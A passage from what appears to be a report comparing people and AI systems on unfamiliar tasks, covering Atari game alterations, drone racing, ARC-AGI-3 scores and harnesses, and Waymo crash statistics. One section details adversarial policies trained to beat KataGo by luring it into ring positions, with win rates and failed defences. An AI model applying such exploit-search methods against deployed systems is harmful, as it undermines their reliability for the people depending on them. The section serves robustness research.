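Other designers select test items that a machine got wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while scores rose steeply among stronger ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that a test filtered this way can overstate how hard the task is for the model used for filtering. According to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language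 Understanding?* (2021), filtering can also remove every example of a skill that the model has already mastered. Giving some items more weight can have a similar but milder effect. Li and colleagues gave triple weight to five games that they judged difficult after trial runs with AI agents.

Testing people only on cases the machine failed makes some sense when their job is to act as its fallback, but the failures have to be those of the machine in use. A test built from an older model's mistakes is a poor guide to where its replacement will need help.

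### Experience, time and tools

Nobody can list all the relevant experience that a person or a general model brings to a test. One task in *ARCANA* relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Of the six people who tried it, one happened to know the law and solved the task. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used that test's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model had probably seen similar puzzles in training.

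Preparation just before the test can differ too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often receive instructions and practice rounds while models receive neither. A model's poor score then may not mean that it lacks the ability. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated an experiment that had found a difference between people and machines in recognising objects. When they made the conditions more equal, the difference disappeared.

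Time limits can favour either side. *AI GameStore* (2026) gave models 120 turns, covering two minutes of play, in each of 100 simple video games. The leading models of the time scored less than 10% of the human median and took much longer than people to think about each move. Letting a game wait for the model is reasonable in a test of understanding, but a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres during each second of delay. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves but not the time spent thinking between them, so its results are little guide to performance on tasks with a deadline.

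A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a test. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) raised one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13 to 99 by giving it pictures instead of grids of numbers, more time, notes and a record of everything it had seen. Human players already saw the games as pictures. The researchers can't rule out that the games were in the model's training data, but that would apply to the low score as well. In a later test of ten public games from AI GameStore, the model scored above the human median with the same harness.

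People sometimes have extra help as well. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. The machine did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. This comparison is useful to an employer, since programmers use such assistants, but it doesn't measure what people can do alone.

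Rare events are also hard to compare, because reports often count the machine's failures and not the person's. If automated taxis illegally pass a stopped school bus 20 times, that number is hard to judge without knowing how many stopped buses they met and how often human drivers illegally pass them. Small counts are also weak evidence. If pilots handled all ten recorded cases of some fault, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

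### Difficulty for whom

Machine-learning researchers usually call unfamiliar inputs "out of distribution". Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that this term is defined by distance from a model's training data. People have no finite training set, so the definition can't show which images are unfamiliar to them. The settings of an image filter can't show this either, because there is no way to say how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast.

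Xu and colleagues propose ranking conditions by how hard people find them. They used existing results from an experiment in which people sorted photographs into 16 categories under 65 distortion conditions, and gave each condition a score:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

The terms $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average accuracy on distorted and undistorted images. Both are on a logit scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The term $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of people's accuracy on undistorted images, on the same scale. Suppose people are about 95% accurate on clear images and 80% accurate on blurred ones, and $s_{ud}$ is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 1.39, so the blurred condition gets a score of about −3.1. If people are also 80% accurate on faded images, that condition gets the same score, however different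 the faded and blurred images look.

The scores fell into four groups, ranging from images with little or no distortion to images on which people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues leave out the last group when they compare errors, because guesses are not evidence of how anyone sees. Convolutional networks, an older design, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion but less human-like errors under heavy distortion, a reversal that an average over all levels could have hidden. No model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's, so the researchers treat agreement between people as the ceiling.

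This scale has the opposite bias from the one it replaces. It would count the faint noise that disrupts networks as no shift, because people can't see it. To choose a fallback, researchers need to measure difficulty for both people and machines and find the conditions in which only one of them fails. Xu and colleagues also regard human-like errors as a sign of trustworthiness, because people can predict them. But such errors make a person less useful as a fallback, since the person is unlikely to correct a mistake they would have made too.

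### A checklist

Some existing guidelines cover parts of this. *BetterBench* (2024) asks test designers to say whether a human score comes from average people or experts, and *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) asks researchers to name the population they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants and any important differences between the human and AI tests. A comparison of possible fallbacks should answer these questions:

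- What did each side score in familiar conditions, and what did it score in unfamiliar ones?
- Were the people typical, expert or the best of a group, and how many took part?
- How did the designers choose the tasks, and did they filter on either side's successes or failures?
- What relevant experience did each side have, and to whom were the conditions unfamiliar?
- Did both sides have the same instructions, time, number of actions, tools and notes?
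- How often did each side meet the event in question, and how often did it fail?
- Was the person in control from the start, or did they take over after a period of watching?

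## Trained game players and racing drones when the task is changed

Games are convenient for comparing how people and machines adapt because a researcher can change one feature and keep everything else the same. Each machine in these experiments was trained on a single game or for a single kind of race.

### Practice time on Atari games

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. It used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring more points. It scored at least 75% as much as a professional games tester on more than half of 49 games.

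Lake and colleagues (2017) compared how long the network and the tester had practised to reach those scores. The network had played each game for about 924 hours and the tester for about two. On Frostbite, a game about building igloos, the network still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester.

Later programs reached superhuman scores on all the Atari games, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). So a program that learns slowly can still surpass people with enough practice, at least if the game stays the same. The two-hour figure also leaves out everything the tester knew before seeing Frostbite.

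### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that earlier knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the rules. A different group of 120 online workers played each version without being told the goal.

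| What changed on the screen | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangerous objects looked attractive and useful ones looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
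| None of these visual cues remained | 20 | 40 |

The last version was so unpleasant that many players gave up, and the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep others playing. The 20-minute average for that version therefore probably understates its difficulty. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

Changes to the physics slowed players less. Turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Like a damaged wing, both changes altered the dynamics, but far more mildly.

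The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game of the same kind, because the full game was too hard for it. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the small game and about 6,500 to finish a redrawn version. The program needed about 4 million for each version. In further tests, hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on did not significantly affect the program's performance. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then by a factor of about two. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patches of a picture alike.

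So the redrawn games were less familiar than the original to people but not to the program, which had no expectations about ladders or monsters. People still learned the redrawn small game about 600 times faster than the program. The program started from scratch on each version, so the experiment measures how fast people and machines learn a game, not what happens when a game they have mastered changes.

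Knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game by the same researchers, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. That ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Altering a game after training

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested how well programs trained on the game Breakout played when the layout changed but the physics stayed the same. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning program, averaged 0.6 points when the paddle was a few pixels higher than in training, and 9.6 when there was an obstacle in the middle of the screen. The researchers' own program, also called Schema Networks, averaged 41.4 and 35.2 in the same two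 games, about as well as its 36.3 on ordinary Breakout.

A3C learns which action to take when the screen looks a certain way, and raising the paddle makes every screen slightly different from those it trained on. Schema Networks instead learns small rules of cause and effect about how objects move and what earns points. To play, it picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. The rules still hold when the paddle is raised, so the program needs no new training.

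The comparison puts A3C at a disadvantage, though. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, which is under an hour of play at the Atari's 60 frames per second. The paper doesn't report its score on ordinary Breakout, so it's impossible to tell how much of its poor performance came from the changes. Schema Networks also received a list of objects instead of a raw picture. When the researchers gave A3C similar information, its score with the raised paddle rose only to 11.1, so this advantage probably explains a small part of the gap. Kansky and colleagues write that people have no trouble with such variations, but they didn't test any people.

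Blüml and colleagues tested both people and programs on altered Atari games. They changed each game's memory while it was running, mostly in ways meant to make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Frostbite, they lined up the ice floes and held them still. They tested up to six deep reinforcement learning programs on each game. Each program had trained on 200 million frames of the original, or about 926 hours of play, and got no further training on the altered version. The people were 128 online volunteers, each of whom practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15.

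To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated the change in performance as

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

where $M$ is the player's score in the old or new version and $R$ is what a player pressing buttons at random would get. On Frostbite, the change was about +480% for people and −96% for DQN. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and got worse on two. One of the two was Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, where the researchers suspect tiredness or a habit of following one safe route. The most robust of the six programs, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

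The raw scores, before and after the change, look less one-sided:

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong: opponent often stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
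| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

DQN lost 89% of its Space Invaders score when the shields moved but still scored well above people. The best program for each game outscored the average person in 14 of the 15 games before the changes and in seven afterwards. Picking the best program for each game favours the machines. People therefore went from clearly behind to roughly level. In some of the altered games people led by a very large margin, and the original scores did not indicate which games those would be.

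Pong shows why the programs failed. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height, and programs trained on Pong learn to use it. In the altered game, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading for the player, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. DQN went from winning almost every point to losing most of them. A map of which parts of the screen matter to such a program highlights the ball and both paddles, so an engineer who checked it would probably have concluded that the program played the way people do.

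A shortcut of this kind does not hurt a program's performance as long as every training game contains it. Some of the programs that Blüml and colleagues tested worked from objects and their positions instead of colours and pixels. These programs handled colour changes well but mostly failed when the gameplay changed, so recognising objects is apparently not enough unless a program has also learned which of them matter.

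There are several reasons to discount the human advantage in this study. The researchers chose variations on which most programs did worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better. People kept learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, which the programs could not do. The paper's sample information page for Freeway players includes the fact that the cars have stopped, a hint no program received. Only about nine people played each game, and their average Frostbite score of 7,540 has a 95% confidence interval from 1,369 to 15,306. These limitations don't explain why a program that crossed a busy road 27 times could fail to cross an empty one.

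### An opponent that looks for weaknesses in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing that went into training KataGo.

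The first version of the attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Once the researchers blocked that trick, the attacker found a better one, in which it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo's estimate of its own chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

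The attacker is otherwise a very weak player and loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent.

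Rings of this kind rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice at judging them. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at the same setting as in the 97% result. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, it won 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. After the developer added positions from that attack to KataGo's training as well, another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at the deeper setting. A third used an entirely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

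Tseng and colleagues also tried two other defences. In the first, an attacker and a defender trained in turn against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, then beat the final defender in 81% of games, but in only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. The second defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a newer design, to test whether the old type caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

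Finding a program's weak points may not require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method called MADRID, which needs no training and searches for situations that a program handles badly.

These results are bad news for anyone who hoped that superhuman play would bring good judgment in every position. But a hostile opponent is different from fog or a broken sensor, because it chooses the conditions. Suppose that condition $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$ and the machine fails in it with probability $f(x)$. Then

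$$\text{ordinary risk} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{hostile risk} = \max_x f(x)$$

where the maximum covers every condition the opponent can bring about. A position that comes up once in 100,000 games and always leads to a loss costs KataGo one ordinary game in 100,000. Against an opponent who can steer the game into that position, it costs every game. Weather also doesn't respond to a repair by looking for the next weakness, and Tseng and colleagues found it cheap to defend against an attack that stays the same.

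The Go results still matter for ordinary changes because the rings that defeated the retrained versions of KataGo looked to people like minor variations on those it had trained on. An engineer who fixes a known fault by adding examples of it to the training data can't assume the fix will cover situations a person would call the same.

Nobody has searched for weaknesses in human Go players the way researchers have in KataGo, because they can't make a fixed copy of a champion and play millions of games against it until an attack works. The experiments therefore don't show that people have fewer weaknesses, only that people can more easily correct the one the ring attack exploits. According to Tseng and colleagues, experienced players can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack, while KataGo was still losing to versions of it after more than a year of extra training.

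### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots steer drones through a series of gates using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies itself using only its own sensors. Swift trained in simulation and raced three human champions in June 2022, in an aircraft hangar near Zurich. The course had seven gates in a space 25 metres square. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best lap was half a second faster than any human lap, according to a Japanese version of the university's press release from NEDO, a Japanese research agency.

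The same release describes the human pilots as more adaptable, because Swift couldn't cope with conditions unlike those of its training, such as a room that was too bright. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly wrote in their paper that Swift's vision system assumes the course looks as it did in training. They added that a human pilot can crash at full speed and still finish the race if the drone works, whereas they had not trained Swift to recover from a crash. This gap in its training is not necessarily a limit on what such a system could learn. In Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the robotics researcher Guido de Croon argued that to beat people on any course, a drone would also have to handle wind, less clearly marked gates and other drones.

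Some of these problems now look smaller. In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international championship in Abu Dhabi. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) describes this as the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. The drone beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in knockout rounds, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The next championship, in January 2026, also included races between several autonomous drones at once, which deals with one item on de Croon's list. MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the Delft team won that event too.

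But in the 2026 contest between people and machines, Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot and world champion, narrowly beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final. According to the institute's own account, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Kim waited for the drone to make a mistake and took the lead when it did. The same team's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. A close final between well-matched racers can go either way, so this one result is weak evidence that people had regained the lead.

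The final is also weak evidence about adaptability, because Kim knew the course by heart. Kim seems to have won by making fewer mistakes under familiar conditions, which is useful in a fallback but different from coping with something new. A direct test would be to move a gate or change the lighting just before the start and compare how much time each side lost. Kim was also in control from the start, so the final didn't test a takeover.

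## People and general models learning games neither has seen

The Atari, Go and drone programs had each trained for one task. A general model, like a person, can bring broad knowledge to a game it has never played, so comparing the two is a closer test of who copes better with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, allows that comparison. The best model's score on it rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

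### How the games work

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player takes one action at a time and sees what changed. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing moves between actions. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules that the player has learned. The designers used only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers. In the climbing game that Dubey and colleagues redrew, people did well largely because they recognised ladders, spikes and a key, an advantage that ARC-AGI-3 mostly removes.

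To check that the games differed, the designers compared the length of one program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the single program could be less than half as long, the games were probably too similar. The designers published 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a contest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones, so tuning a system on the public games should help little. Unless noted otherwise, the model scores below come from the 55 private games for testing commercial models.

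### What a score means

A model earns points for finishing a level in few actions. Its score for a level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions the median person needed, counting only people who finished the level, and $a$ is the number the model needed. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, it scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that never finishes scores zero. The 1.15 limits the reward for stumbling on a shortcut.

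Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the model finished, so a model that completes only the first four gets at most 67%, however efficient it was. The overall score is the average across games.

This makes the result easy to misread as a success rate. A model that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people would score only about 8%. A model that finished nothing except the first level of each five-level game, at human pace, would score nearly as much, at 6.7%. (ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the 100-action example could not occur in an official test.)

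Most people wouldn't score 100% either, because many don't finish and so miss the levels that carry the most weight in the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores from March to December 2026

When the test came out in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. All of these scores are less than a tenth of what a model would get for finishing only the introductory levels at human pace. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two newer models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

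In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the provider adapter. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

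ARC Prize also counted the actions in one run with the second harness, which scored 98.6%. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, making it more efficient than a typical successful player. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally carries out the solution about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

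Other developers caught up within weeks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard-harness scores that ARC Prize released with its annual results on December 4:

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

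Only a handful of models have done this well. In ARC Prize's list, a DeepSeek model from October solved 78% of the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the answer is a single picture, but scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10%. Whether AI now learns unfamiliar games as well as people do therefore depends on the model.

Results were different in ARC Prize's contest for outside developers, where commercial models could not compete because ARC Prize allowed no internet access during scoring. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games with a neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried those first. Contest entries are built for ARC-AGI-3, so they are closer to specialist systems than to general models, but even they had not reached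 the human reference of 100%.

### How the leading models play

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers looked at its games and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, and a long game can take hundreds of moves.

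GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and old material was summarised instead of deleted. The model also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI noticed that it spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

Astra's results fit this explanation. ARC Prize tested it at six settings for how much it reasons before answering. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, but at least 96.7% at every setting with its reasoning preserved, including the setting with no extra reasoning. Much of the extra thinking in the standard harness probably went into recovering ideas the model had already had.

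Astra also writes unusually compact notes. In one game with bars of different colours, part of its plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour codes and the number after "to" is the new length. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes of this kind, but found Astra's more precise and informative. Notes matter most with the standard harness, where a model keeps only what it writes down.

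The models also check the rules they have inferred against what happens on the screen. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting and one for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with the observed grid. A mismatch meant that one of the inferred rules was wrong.

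*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model follow this procedure from the start. (It is a different system from the Schema Networks that played Breakout.) The model first decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against every move so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official test. The 95% is slightly inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

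A working model of the game also explains how a machine can need so few actions. The scoring counts only moves in the real game, so the machine can test a thousand plans in its own reasoning, or in a program it has written, and then make only the moves of the plan that worked. People plan ahead too, but they can't check nearly as many plans, and ARC Prize's testers had neither code nor a notepad. Astra's official scores didn't depend on the code experiment, though, so its advantage can't have come only from better tools.

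Lake and colleagues thought in 2017 that people had causal models that neural networks lacked. In these games, Astra's notes and programs serve the same purpose as those models.

### Did the model or the harness earn the score?

ARC Prize's designers were wary of harnesses from the beginning. If a programmer studies the games and builds a harness that tells a model how to approach them, some of the intelligence behind the result is the programmer's. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores achieved with such a harness don't measure progress towards general intelligence, because the harness's success doesn't carry over to games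 its makers haven't seen.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) applied the objection to Astra's 99.9% score. The same model scored 37 points lower with the standard harness, so the surrounding software made a large difference.

But preserving a model's reasoning doesn't tell it how to play. The provider adapter contains no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. A human tester who forgot every plan after each key press and had only a few written notes would presumably do much worse than 48%. Deleting the reasoning therefore makes the comparison with people less fair, even if it simplifies the comparison between models.

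François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, took a similar position after OpenAI published its findings in July. The Decoder quotes him as accepting general settings that were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It still thinks a future human-level system should solve the games with the standard harness. That is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points.

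Scores also rose substantially when the harness stayed the same. With the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. With the harness that preserves reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. Restoring a model's memory can't explain those gains. Most plausibly, the standard harness had prevented the models from using some of their ability, and the models also got much better.

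Schema is a harder case because it does give the model a method to follow. But the method is general. Writing down a theory, testing it and revising it would help with almost any unfamiliar machine, and the harness achieved high scores across all 25 public games. Astra seems to follow much of this method without instructions to do so. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in April that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own models, as happened earlier with prompting a model to reason step by step.

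Somebody choosing a fallback would install both the model and its software, so it matters little to them which one produced the result. They need to know whether the whole system still works on a problem that nobody had in mind when building it. The private games are fairly good evidence on this point, but a developer could generate many games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, which would make the format familiar even if each private game was new. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Several models quickly passed 97%, which could have happened because leading models had become generally better at learning or because several companies had started practising for this test.

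### What the games leave out

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as having a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and definite goals, and says the test does not represent the complexity of the real world.

The fixed rules of these games make learning much easier. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can be enough to reject a wrong theory. A plant operator who opens a valve and sees the pressure reading fall can't be sure that opening the valve lowered the pressure, because the pressure may have been falling anyway or the gauge may be faulty.

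Mistakes in these games also do little harm. A player can reverse many of them with the undo key or by restarting the level, which takes only a few extra actions. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, is small. Players can therefore press a key just to see what it does. A driver on an icy road has much less freedom to experiment, and a doctor can't reset a patient's condition and try again.

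The rules of each game also stay the same once the player has mastered them. New levels introduce new elements, but the player knows that a new level has begun. In the altered Atari games, by contrast, programs failed because something changed after training. A model could be excellent at learning unfamiliar rules from the beginning but slow to notice that familiar rules no longer apply.

AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, tests this more directly. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), Warrier and colleagues let players explore each world without a goal or score. The players then had to predict hidden parts of a scene, reach a goal, or detect that the world's rules had changed. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading models tested. More computing power helped the models in some worlds but not in others. Those models date from before the large gains on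 ARC-AGI-3, so the result now mainly describes the human lead in 2025. The test would be worth repeating, because noticing a change in the rules is a large part of a fallback's job.

Results from other comparisons with people have moved in the same direction as those from ARC-AGI-3. In AI GameStore, by Ying and colleagues, models at first scored far below the human median, but a later model beat that median on ten of the games. In Learn2Play Bench, the best agent already had a higher average score than the top students. These tests use different games, players and scoring, so the trend is less likely to come from a peculiarity of ARC-AGI-3.

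None of them required the model to act in real time. Even AI GameStore's games pause while a model thinks, and ARC-AGI-3's designers made it turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes. OpenAI's other examples of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability include a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That is good evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar material, but this game is also turn-based.

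Thinking also costs money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. The price will probably fall, and it would already be trivial for a chemical plant with a developing fault. Speed is more of an obstacle. A model that reasons for a minute before each step might help an operator who has twenty minutes to find out why a tank is overheating, which is a problem somewhat like these games. But a driver whose car has just begun to slide must react in under a second, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is no evidence that a model could react that fast.

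## Driving: average crash rates and unusual road scenes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, and on average they crash much less. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through roadworks, and in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways.

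### Matching Waymo's crashes to people's

Waymo has to report more of its crashes than people do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators of automated cars to report even minor damage. Human crash records come mostly from the police, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to them. Waymo's safety page therefore focuses on crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. This adjustment favours Waymo but explains little of the difference. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

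Location makes a bigger difference. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If researchers compared Waymo's San Francisco taxis with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would be 66% instead of 90%. Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, includes only passenger vehicles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It leaves out freeways, where it says it has too few miles for a comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage records give only annual averages.

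The human crash rate must also count vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts each taxi that was in a crash. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

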